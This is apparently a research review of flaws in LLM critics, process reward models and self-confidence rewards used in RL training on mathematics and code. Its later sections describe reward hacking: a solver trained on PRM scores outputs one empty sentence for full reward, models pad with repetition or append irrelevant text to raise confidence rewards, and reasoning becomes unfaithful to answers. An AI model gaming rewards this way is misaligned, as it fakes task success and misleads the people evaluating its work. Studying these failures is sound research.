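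| Training | Wrong solutions accepted | Correct solutions rejected | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 496 | 171 | 667 |
| Plain GRPO | 72 | 405 | 477 |
| Perplexity-aware GRPO | 110 | 272 | 382 |

Compared with plain GRPO, the new method accepted 38 more wrong solutions and rejected 133 fewer correct ones. Its whole advantage came from being less strict. It was no better at catching errors, including fluent ones. It accepted 47 of Qwen2's own 315 wrong solutions, while plain GRPO accepted 37. For Llama 3.1, the false positive rate rose from an average of 6% to 14%. On these figures, a developer mainly worried about fluent wrong reasoning would do better with plain GRPO, as long as they can tolerate it rejecting many correct solutions.

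The low-perplexity bias also leads judges to reject unfamiliar correct work, and the method may have reduced this. Under plain GRPO, Qwen2 rejected 173 of Mistral's 315 correct solutions. With the perplexity weights and class averaging, it rejected 107. But it also rejected fewer of its own correct solutions (78 instead of 109), so part of the drop is because it became less likely to reject solutions in general.

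Comparing the critic's BI on its own solutions with its BI on Mistral's roughly separates the two. For Qwen2, this gap was 63.5 points before training, 28.9 after plain GRPO and 18.4 after the new method. Plain GRPO therefore produced most of the reduction. This may be because the training set was balanced, so knowing which model had written a solution didn't help the critic predict whether it was correct.

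Llama 3.1 doesn't fit the pattern. Its gap fell from 48.3 points to 10.5 with plain GRPO, but only to 20.3 with the perplexity-aware version. The strictness of the plain GRPO critic could partly explain this, since a critic that rejects almost every wrong solution can't treat authors very differently. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that the weights reduced Llama 3.1's bias.

Authorship is only a proxy for perplexity. A direct check would repeat the original regression on the trained critics to see whether the BI still falls as perplexity rises. Tian and colleagues instead plotted how often the critic answered "correct" and "wrong" during training for solutions of low, medium and high perplexity. The curves were closer together with their method than with plain GRPO, which they interpret as more balanced exploration. However, the curves don't separate accurate verdicts from mistaken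 ones. If low-perplexity solutions in the training set were more often correct, even a perfect critic would answer "correct" more often for them, and its curves would stay apart.

They also tested the two changes separately, using Qwen2. Without class averaging, accuracy was 78.52% and the average size of the BI was 24.13. The perplexity weights alone raised accuracy by 3.8 points over plain GRPO, compared with 5.0 points for the full method.

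By contrast, Tian and colleagues report that accuracy dropped significantly without the perplexity weights, even though the BI became noticeably smaller. They probably mean smaller than under plain GRPO, because they mark 24.13 as the second-best BI in this comparison. Either way, better balance did not improve accuracy much, and they conclude that minimising the BI is not enough.

The perplexity weights therefore seem to improve learning, but it is less clear that they do so by correcting a bias. They might help simply by giving more influence to unusual verdicts. Shuffling the weights among the solutions in each group would test this. If the shuffled weights worked equally well, the improvement would not depend on perplexity.

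It is also unclear why plain GRPO made the critics so strict. The graded reward may be one cause. Once all five critiques reject a wrong solution, the critic can still get a higher reward by locating the error better, so training continues to reinforce the language of finding faults. Training has no similar effect once all five accept a correct solution. As a result, the critic may start to report errors in correct solutions too.

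The difference in maximum reward (1.7 for a wrong solution, 0.9 for a correct one) is a less likely cause. Plain GRPO largely cancels it by dividing by the standard deviation. Dr. GRPO omits this step, yet it produced less strict critics than plain GRPO for two of the three models.

### Critics that reject everything

An uneven mix of labels can make a critic strict much more abruptly. In *Critique to Verify*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math models to check solutions, rewarding each correct verdict. In one experiment, where about 75% of the training solutions were wrong, the model soon learned to answer "False" to nearly everything, which earns the reward about three times out of four without any checking. Sampling correct and wrong solutions in equal numbers solved the problem.

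A critic that rejects everything has no low-perplexity bias, because its verdict never varies. So when a critic accepts fewer fluent errors during training, that is evidence of better checking only if it still accepts correct work.

*RL Tango* (2025), which trains a solver and a verifier together, also reports this collapse. The solver is usually wrong at first, so most of the verifier's early labels are negative, and the verifier collapsed under plain GRPO. Reweighting the advantages by class fixed the problem.

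*CoVerRL* (2026) describes a system that has no answer key and treats the majority answer as correct. Its verifier ended up recognising almost no correct answers. The paper attributes this to a lack of variety among solutions that reach the majority answer. These tend to reason alike, while wrong solutions differ widely, so the verifier learned far more about what wrong solutions look like. Balanced sampling also prevented the collapse here.

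Balanced labels are thus necessary but not sufficient. Tian and colleagues trained critics with plain GRPO on a set that was exactly half correct, and the critics still became too strict.

Yang, Wang and colleagues had the opposite problem with proofs. Their untrained verifiers were permissive, accepting proofs in short critiques but needing long ones to explain a rejection. GRPO gives every critique the same total influence by dividing its contribution by its length, so each token in a short critique counts for more. Short acceptances that were correct by luck therefore got a strong boost per token, and the verifiers drifted towards very short or nearly empty critiques.

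Giving every token equal weight instead, as in a method called DAPO, led to long and repetitive critiques. Yang, Wang and colleagues mixed the two schemes:

weight per token = 0.6 × 1/(number of critiques × length of this critique) + 0.4 × 1/(total length of all critiques)

If one critique has 100 tokens and another has 900, GRPO gives the short one 50% of the total influence, DAPO gives it 10%, and the mixture gives it 34%. The mixture kept training stable for more than 300 steps.

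The training proofs also varied in style on purpose. They included 3,688 correct reference solutions written by people, as well as model-written proofs with subtle gaps. The set probably contains many correct proofs with high perplexity under a language model and many wrong ones with low perplexity. It could therefore counter a low-perplexity bias through the data instead of through weights, although the study didn't measure perplexity.

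Although the training data was varied, the benefit still depended on how the proofs were written. The 8-billion-parameter verifier's accuracy rose by 5.2 points on the main test set, from 71.6% to 76.8%, but by only 3.3, 2.5 and 1.5 points on versions rewritten in the style of a textbook, a research article and a maths forum, respectively. Its accuracy on the forum versions was only 58.2%.

Model-based verifiers more often err by accepting wrong solutions, but strict verifiers are not unusual. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifiers, cites the reward model AceMath-7B-RM, which accepts only 2.0% of wrong solutions but rejects 39.2% of correct ones. Qwen2's error rates after plain GRPO were similar.

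### Other ways to debias a critic

Most other recent work on debiasing targets cues that an experimenter can insert into a text, such as length or confident wording. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) covers 12 such biases. Perplexity is not one of them, but the paper's experiment shows that this kind of training is promising but can go wrong.

They measured how often a judge switched from a correct choice between two answers to a wrong one after they inserted a misleading cue. Qwen2.5-7B did this 26.9% of the time. They then had GPT-4o write plausible wrong answers that contained the cues, and used GRPO to train the judge to prefer the better answer. The rate fell to 10.8%. The same training without these examples lowered it to 20.7%, so roughly 6 of the 16 points came from learning to judge better in general.

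Before training, the cues lowered the judge's accuracy from 71.8% to 61.4%. After training, its accuracy was 72.1% without the cues and 77.4% with them. A judge that ignored the cues should do about equally well in both conditions, so the trained judge was probably still using them.

In most of these tests, and in the training examples, the worse answer contained the cue. The judge may therefore have learned the opposite bias, treating a confident tone or a citation as a sign of a bad answer. Similarly, a critic trained only on fluent wrong solutions could learn to treat fluency as a sign of error. Tian and colleagues' weights avoid this risk because they apply to both correct and wrong solutions.

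*FairJudge* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) combines supervised training, learning from pairs of better and worse judgements, and GRPO. It reports reductions in selected biases related to cues such as position, length, format and the model that wrote the answer.

Researchers can also correct a judge without retraining it. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared several such strategies on five judges and 400 chat comparisons. Only five combinations of judge and strategy produced significant improvements, the largest of which was 11.5 percentage points, for a Claude model. Style affected the judges' choices much more than answer order did.

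In *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026), the judge or a separate critic rereads a verdict alongside the definition of a bias and decides whether there is clear evidence of that bias. This method seems better suited to visible cues like length than to perplexity, which has no obvious effect on a judge's written reasons.

Another approach changes the judge's activations while it runs. In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) added fixed vectors to a model's activations and cut unjustified self-preference by up to 97%. But the effect was unstable when the judge was right to prefer its own answer, so the intervention can also disrupt correct verdicts.

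A more basic weakness of most training methods is that they reward the critic's verdict but not its reasoning, so a critic can earn the reward by rejecting a fluent wrong solution because of an imaginary error. Even critiques filtered for the right verdict can be unsound. Yang, Guo and colleagues checked 30 of their filtered critiques by hand for each of two models and found that the content was accurate in only 77% to 80%. Tian and colleagues partly address this problem by rewarding the critic for naming the first wrong step, which it is unlikely to do by guessing.

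*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) rewards a proof verifier for how closely its analysis agrees with an expert's, as judged by a second model. The system then accepts a proof only if it passes all eight separate checks.

If each check wrongly accepted a flawed proof 70% of the time, and the checks were independent, the proof would pass all eight only 6% of the time. Requiring all eight to pass also rejects more correct proofs. A verifier that accepts a correct proof 95% of the time would approve it in all eight checks only 66% of the time. Repetition helps much less when the checks share a bias. If a flawed proof passes one check because its wording is predictable to the verifier, the other checks will tend to make the same mistake, because they read the same wording with the same weights.

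## Training a solver on a reward that fluent text can satisfy

A solver trained on a flawed evaluator's scores can learn to write whatever the evaluator overrates. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) studied this with process reward models (PRMs). They first tested which changes to a solution affect its score, then trained a small solver on PRM scores alone.

### What moves a PRM's score

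The first tests used two open 7-billion-parameter PRMs, one from Skywork and one from the Qwen family. Skywork's PRM estimates the chance of reaching the right answer, so the researchers used its score for the last step as the reward. The Qwen PRM looks for the first error, so they used its lowest step score.

GPT-4o altered either solutions from ProcessBench or the questions paired with them. The table gives the average change in reward, on a scale from 0 to 1.

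| Change | Qwen PRM | Skywork PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| More words | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Fewer words | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reordering within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Question swapped for another | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Numbers in the question changed | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| False assumption added to a step | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |

The first four changes leave the reasoning intact, and they barely changed either PRM's rewards. The effect of corrupted reasoning was much less consistent. Skywork's reward hardly fell when a step contained a false assumption. Qwen's fell by 0.78 on average, but many of the corrupted solutions kept their high rewards.

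Some of these misses are defensible. In the paper's example of a false assumption, a solution that computes a remainder adds an assumption that two numbers are greater than 20, then continues as before. If the final answer is still right, a PRM that estimates the chance of success should lower its score little, if at all. The results for swapped questions are unclear. According to the text, Skywork's PRM usually cut the reward by about 0.8 and Qwen's barely changed it, but in the table Qwen's reward fell further on average than Skywork's.

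Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) had found earlier, in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, that reward models can often work without being given the question. A solver wrote several solutions to each problem, and a reward model scored them and picked the highest-scoring one. The table shows average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks, with 16 solutions per problem for the Qwen solver and eight for the Llama solver.

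| Solver | Reward model | No selection | Normal input | Question removed | Question swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | Skywork PRM 1.5B | 64.4% | 66.5% | 66.1% | 65.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | Skywork PRM 7B | 64.4% | 67.4% | 67.2% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B, outcome only | 24.8% | 35.2% | 32.2% | 24.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B PRM | 24.8% | 33.0% | 31.1% | 23.2% |

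Without the question, the reward models kept most of their benefit, though the Llama models lost between a fifth and a third of it. With the wrong question, the benefit disappeared in three of the four cases. Xu and colleagues concluded that reward models measure whether a text is consistent with itself and with the question, but not whether the reasoning solves the problem.

That claim goes further than the results do. Solutions usually repeat the problem's numbers and goal, so a careful human marker could also grade many of them without seeing the question. The reward models also plainly used the question when they had it, since swapping it made a difference. The experiment does establish that a coherent solution can earn a high score when the reward model isn't shown the problem. A solver trained on such scores could learn to write coherent text without getting better at solving problems.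 Xu and colleagues did not measure perplexity.

### Reward without accuracy

Tiwari and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small 2024 model, on problems from the 2024 AIME, a hard American high-school math competition. The only reward was a PRM's score.

With the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Skywork's PRM, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, but accuracy on the 2024 AIME never exceeded 4%, or about one of its 30 problems.

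With Qwen's PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within the first 100 steps of training and accuracy fell to zero. The solver had learned to answer every problem with the single sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The sentence contains no error, so a reward based on the worst step does not penalise it. This failure comes more from the reward rule than from fluent wrong reasoning, because the output contains no reasoning. Giving no reward to solutions without a final answer would probably have prevented it.

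The low accuracy is limited evidence about the PRMs because the solver was so weak. If it solved each problem 2% of the time and wrote eight solutions per problem, all eight would be wrong on 85% of problems. A perfect evaluator would give those eight the same reward, and the solver would learn nothing from those problems. Accuracy might therefore have stayed near zero with any reward. A comparison run that rewarded right answers would have shown how much accuracy could improve.

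A PRM, however, gives those eight wrong solutions eight different scores, so training always has something to reinforce. On hard problems, it mostly reinforces the wrong solutions that the PRM scores highest. The rise in reward is the more informative result, because it happened when almost none of the solutions were correct.

The paper also reports that text optimised to raise the score could raise it for flawed solutions, and that this worked much better against the smallest PRM than against the two larger ones.

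### How much of the gain was style

To find out what Skywork's PRM had been rewarding, the researchers had the trained solver's solutions to 2025 AIME problems rephrased. The solver had not trained on these problems. If the reward had risen because the reasoning was better, rephrasing the solutions should not change their reward.

| Solutions | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.246 |
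| After training | 0.641 |
| After training, rephrased | 0.472 |

Training raised the reward by 0.395. Rephrasing removed 0.169 of that gain, or 43%, which Tiwari and colleagues attribute to style. They attribute the remaining 0.226 to content.

The calculation lacks a control because the untrained solver's solutions were not also rephrased. If rephrasing lowered their reward from 0.246 to 0.226, for example, then 0.02 of the trained solver's drop would not be due to training, and style would account for 0.149 of the gain, or 38%.

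Rephrasing can also damage content. The solutions came from a weak model attempting problems far too hard for it, so they were probably muddled. A rewriter can easily drop a step from such a solution or make a hidden error obvious, and a lower PRM score would then be justified.

The 43% may also be too low, because rephrasing changes words and sentence structure but leaves the length, layout and number of steps mostly as they were. A solver could learn to imitate the outline of a good solution, and that part of the gain would survive rephrasing and count as content. With accuracy near zero, better mathematics is unlikely to explain more than half of the gain. The 43% is best read as a rough estimate of how much of the gain depended on the exact wording.

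Tiwari and colleagues call current PRMs "fluency detectors", but the label fits their first test poorly. Rephrasing changed Skywork's reward by only 0.02 in that test, compared with 0.169 after training. The two tests used different versions of the PRM (7 billion parameters in the first, 1.5 billion in the second) and different problems, which may explain some of the difference. The solver may also have learned during training to use particular phrases that the PRM overrates and that seldom occur in ordinary solutions. In that case, the PRM would be sensitive to certain wordings rather than having a general preference for fluent text.

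The first test does not rule out such a preference either. GPT-4o rephrases a fluent solution into another fluent one, so a PRM that responded only to fluency would also give both the same score. The rewriting test proposed earlier would be fairer because it includes versions with high perplexity.

The study did not measure perplexity, so it can't show that the PRM preferred predictable text. The solver and Skywork's PRM both come from Qwen2.5 models, so the solver's writing was probably predictable to the PRM's underlying model before training began. We don't know whether that writing became more predictable as the reward rose.

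### When the model's own confidence is the reward

Some training methods use no separate evaluator and reward a solver for high confidence in its own output. Researchers developed them because answer keys and tests are expensive, and because a model is often more confident when its answer is correct.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, compared three such rewards. In the formulas, T is the number of tokens in the solution y, and pₜ is the model's probability distribution over the next token at position t:

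- log-probability reward = (1/T) · Σ log pₜ(yₜ)
- entropy reward = −(1/T) · Σ H(pₜ)
- self-certainty = (1/T) · Σ KL(U ‖ pₜ)

The log-probability reward is the log-perplexity with its sign reversed. The solver gets more reward when it assigns higher probability to its own text, so the reward is entirely a bias toward low perplexity. H is entropy, which is highest when all tokens are equally likely and zero when one token is certain. KL(U ‖ pₜ) measures how far pₜ is from U, the uniform distribution over the vocabulary.

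A four-token vocabulary is enough to show how the three behave at a single position. The log-probability column gives the values for when the model picks its most likely token.

| Probabilities | Log-probability reward | Entropy reward | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | −1.39 | −1.39 | 0 |
| 0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | −0.36 | −0.94 | 0.43 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | −0.03 | −0.17 | 2.08 |

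All three rise as the model becomes more certain, and none depends on which token is correct. Zhang and colleagues proved, under simplifying assumptions, that training on any of the three lowers the model's entropy.

A standard result in reinforcement learning shows where this leads. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, start from the usual objective, which is to maximise the reward r minus β times a penalty for moving away from the original model. The best possible new model then gives each solution a probability proportional to

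original probability × exp(r / β)

If r is the negative log-perplexity under the original model, exp(r / β) equals perplexity to the power −1/β. Training therefore shifts probability from surprising solutions to predictable ones. In the invented example from the start of the report, a wrong solution with one false step had a log-perplexity of 0.074, and a correct one in unfamiliar wording had 0.223. With β = 0.1, training would multiply the odds of writing the wrong solution instead of the correct one by exp((0.223 − 0.074)/0.1), or about 4.4.

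He et al. call this sharpening. They prove that it happens with a related reward, where the model writes several solutions and is rewarded for those that match the most common answer. If the most common answer stays the same and training keeps making it more likely, its probability approaches 1 whether it is right or wrong. They extend the argument to the confidence rewards.

### Early gains

Training on confidence raises scores at first. In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B, a model without chat training, on 7,500 problems from the MATH training set, with self-certainty as the only reward. They compared this method with ordinary GRPO, which rewarded right answers on the same problems.

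| Training | MATH500 | GSM8K | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4% | 67.3% | 9.3% |
| Rewarded for right answers | 63.6% | 82.6% | 8.5% |
| Rewarded for self-certainty | 61.2% | 79.2% | 15.3% |

Rewarding self-certainty worked nearly as well as rewarding correct answers in mathematics, and better in programming, which neither run had trained on. It also worked on larger models. It raised Qwen2.5-14B from 67.4% to 77.0% on MATH500, while rewarding correct answers raised it to 75.8%. Random rewards made Qwen2.5-3B much worse, so training on just any reward doesn't produce these gains.

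Most of the improvement came in the first ten updates. By then, the 3B model scored 61.8% on MATH500 and 81.1% on GSM8K, slightly higher than at the end of training. It seems unlikely that a model learns much mathematics in ten updates without seeing an answer.

Zhang and colleagues found a simpler explanation for the same model. On MATH500, they counted correct answers separately from answers in the required format, which puts a box around the final result.

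| Updates | Right answer, right format | Right answer, wrong format | All right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 31 | 291 |
| 20 | 288 | 1 | 289 |
| 40 | 261 | 0 | 261 |

(The paper gives the last total as 235, but its own breakdown lists 235 as the number of wrong answers.) After 20 updates, the model scored higher because it had learned to put its answers in the box. It found no more right answers than before, and after 40 updates it found 30 fewer than at the start.

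Formatting probably explains much of Zhao and colleagues' early gain in mathematics too, since they used the same base model and problems. But it can't fully explain the gains of every model, because Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had seen far more mathematics, kept improving for 80 updates in Zhang and colleagues' tests.

### Later decline

The next table shows accuracy on MATH500 in Zhang and colleagues' runs with the log-probability reward.

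| Model | Start | 20 updates | 40 | 60 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 52.4% | collapsed | – | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 63.6% | 57.9% | 53.4% | 49.4% | collapsed |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 58.7% | 68.3% | 68.3% | 70.4% | 66.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.1% | 62.1% | 62.9% | 61.3% | 57.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.2% | 61.9% | 63.7% | 65.5% | 66.5% |

Two teams got conflicting results with self-certainty. In Zhang and colleagues' run, Qwen2.5-3B peaked at 58.3% but had dropped to 49.6% after 60 updates. Zhao and colleagues report 61.2% for the same model after what seems to be one pass through the data, or about 58 updates. The teams used different software and possibly different learning rates, so small set-up choices seem to matter a great deal.

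He et al. asked whether better settings could prevent the decline. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems with five rewards, including self-certainty, and varied four settings for each. Nearly every run got better and then worse. Even with the most stable combination of settings, the model collapsed after about 1,000 updates. When they rewarded the most common answer, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell, much as happened with Skywork's PRM.

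In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found the same rise and fall in programming. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on 6,753 problems. With the entropy reward, it peaked at 16.6% on LiveCodeBench after 30 updates, while a run rewarded for passing tests reached 15.4% after 100. With the self-certainty reward, accuracy had fallen to 9.3% by update 200. Brief confidence training didn't help later training on tests. Training on tests reached 15.1% when it followed 50 updates of self-certainty training, about the same as without them, and only 12.0% when it followed 105.

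### Why confidence training goes wrong

A model can raise its confidence without improving its solution. Suppose a 200-token solution has an average log-probability of −0.5 per token, and the model adds 800 tokens of repetition at −0.01 each. The average rises to −0.108, which lowers the perplexity from 1.65 to 1.11.

Models learn to exploit rewards that fluent text can satisfy. When Zhao et al. trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on the log-probability reward, its answers kept getting longer and its accuracy fell. He et al. saw repetition with both the log-probability and the entropy rewards. If the reward multiplies the token probabilities instead of averaging their logarithms, answers shrink, because the easiest way to raise the reward is to write very little.

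Self-certainty seems harder to exploit unless the scorer stays fixed. Zhao and colleagues had the original model compute the self-certainty of the solver's text throughout training. After about 100 updates, the solver began to add a second, already solved problem to its answers. The reward rose and accuracy collapsed. This did not happen when the scorer changed along with the solver. The added text is coherent but irrelevant to the question, so it exploits much the same weakness that Xu and colleagues found in reward models.

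In Jin and colleagues' runs, answers shrank from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049, although all four rewards were averages. The models started with long, hesitant reasoning, and dropping the hesitant parts was probably the easiest way to raise the average. When the reward was for passing tests, answers stayed at about 5,300 tokens.

Zhang and colleagues think that the loss of hesitation causes the decline. They measured the frequency of 14 words, such as "but", "wait", "check" and "alternatively", that often mark where a model reconsiders. These words tend to appear where the model is uncertain, so a reward for certainty discourages them. In Qwen3-1.7B, their frequency fell from 0.054 to 0.034 over 80 updates of self-certainty training.

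One of their examples asks for the remainder when a degree-ten polynomial is divided by x² − 1, which is −13x + 3. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B found this remainder after about 2,800 tokens but kept checking until it hit the length limit, so it never gave a final answer. After 40 updates with the entropy reward, it gave a short, correct solution.

After 80 updates, the solver used an even shorter method, replacing every x² with 1. Each step was right until the last, where it added 5x + 7x − 12x − 8x − 5x and got −5x instead of −13x. It gave −5x + 3 as the answer without checking. Setting x = 1 would have exposed the mistake, since the polynomial equals −10 there and −5x + 3 equals −2. A reward for confidence had helped to produce this tidy textbook solution with one wrong sum, the kind of text that raised concern in the earlier sections.

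However, entropy alone doesn't predict which models will decline. Zhang and colleagues found that models with high initial entropy gained most from confidence training. But in experiments by He and colleagues, models without further training beforehand started with higher entropy and collapsed sooner, in both the Qwen and Llama families. He and colleagues argue that the outcome depends on whether the model's confidence initially matches correctness.

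Their test on single problems supports this. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 MATH500 problems, one at a time, with the log-probability reward. On 22 of them, the model's most likely answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and training only made the model more confident in it. Two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. The outcome seemed to depend on whether the solution with the highest reward was usually correct.

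Training sometimes helped even when the rewarded answers were mostly wrong, which is harder to fit into this account. After training on one problem whose highest-reward solution was mostly wrong, the model solved two other problems that it had previously got wrong. Training on just 32 problems, nearly all with a wrong majority answer, also raised scores on two competition benchmarks. Rewarding wrong answers can't teach correct mathematics, so these gains presumably come from something more general, such as better formatting or less random output. Training sets of 512 or more problems caused a collapse, but sets of up to 128 did not. He et al. suggest that small sets change the model too little to harm it.

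### Does confidence stay tied to correctness?

How well a model's confidence separates right from wrong answers after confidence training appears to depend on the task and on how long training lasts. On MATH500, Zhao and colleagues found that self-certainty separated them better after confidence training than after training on right answers. Jin and colleagues found the reverse in programming after 105 updates. Confidence had risen for both correct and incorrect programs, and the gap between them had narrowed.

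*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a 2026 survey, states that entropy rewards are informative only if the model already gives good solutions a useful share of probability and its confidence correlates with correctness on the problems in question. Both conditions are in line with He and colleagues' argument. Neither is easy to check without correct answers, which these methods are meant to work without.

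A model can grow more confident in wrong solutions even when it is rewarded for right answers. *Momentum for Reasoning* (2026) tracked entropy at the tokens where a solution's direction is decided. Entropy fell for all solutions during training, but it fell faster for wrong ones, and by the end the model was more certain at these tokens in wrong solutions than in right ones. *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* (2026) reports a related result for two Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on 20 mathematics problems each. When the models restarted a wrong solution from a passage where they had been confident, they usually went wrong again. Restarting from an uncertain passage led to the right answer more often, but a reward for low entropy would discourage such passages.

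### Rewards with an outside check

He and colleagues also tried a reward that a model can compute without relying on its confidence. The task was to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target, which is hard to do but easy to check. The model wrote an expression and then judged whether it was correct. After about 200 updates, the solver began to exploit the judge, and the share of accurate verdicts dropped. That share then recovered, and accuracy on the task kept rising. The judge only had to do some arithmetic, so the result doesn't carry over to proofs or long solutions.

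An answer key removes the flawed evaluator but leaves the written reasoning unchecked. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of puzzle and rewarded only the final answer. They measured how much the model's answer depended on its reasoning by cutting the reasoning short at each token and checking whether the answer's probability changed. They also measured whether the reasoning was complete enough for GPT-4o-mini to reach the same answer from it, both with and without the question.

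The first measure fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and the second on 17. On many tasks the model's answer was in effect fixed before it began to reason, and the text that followed was vague or irrelevant. Yu and colleagues raised both measures without losing accuracy by adding them to the reward, or by first training the model on a small set of good worked solutions.
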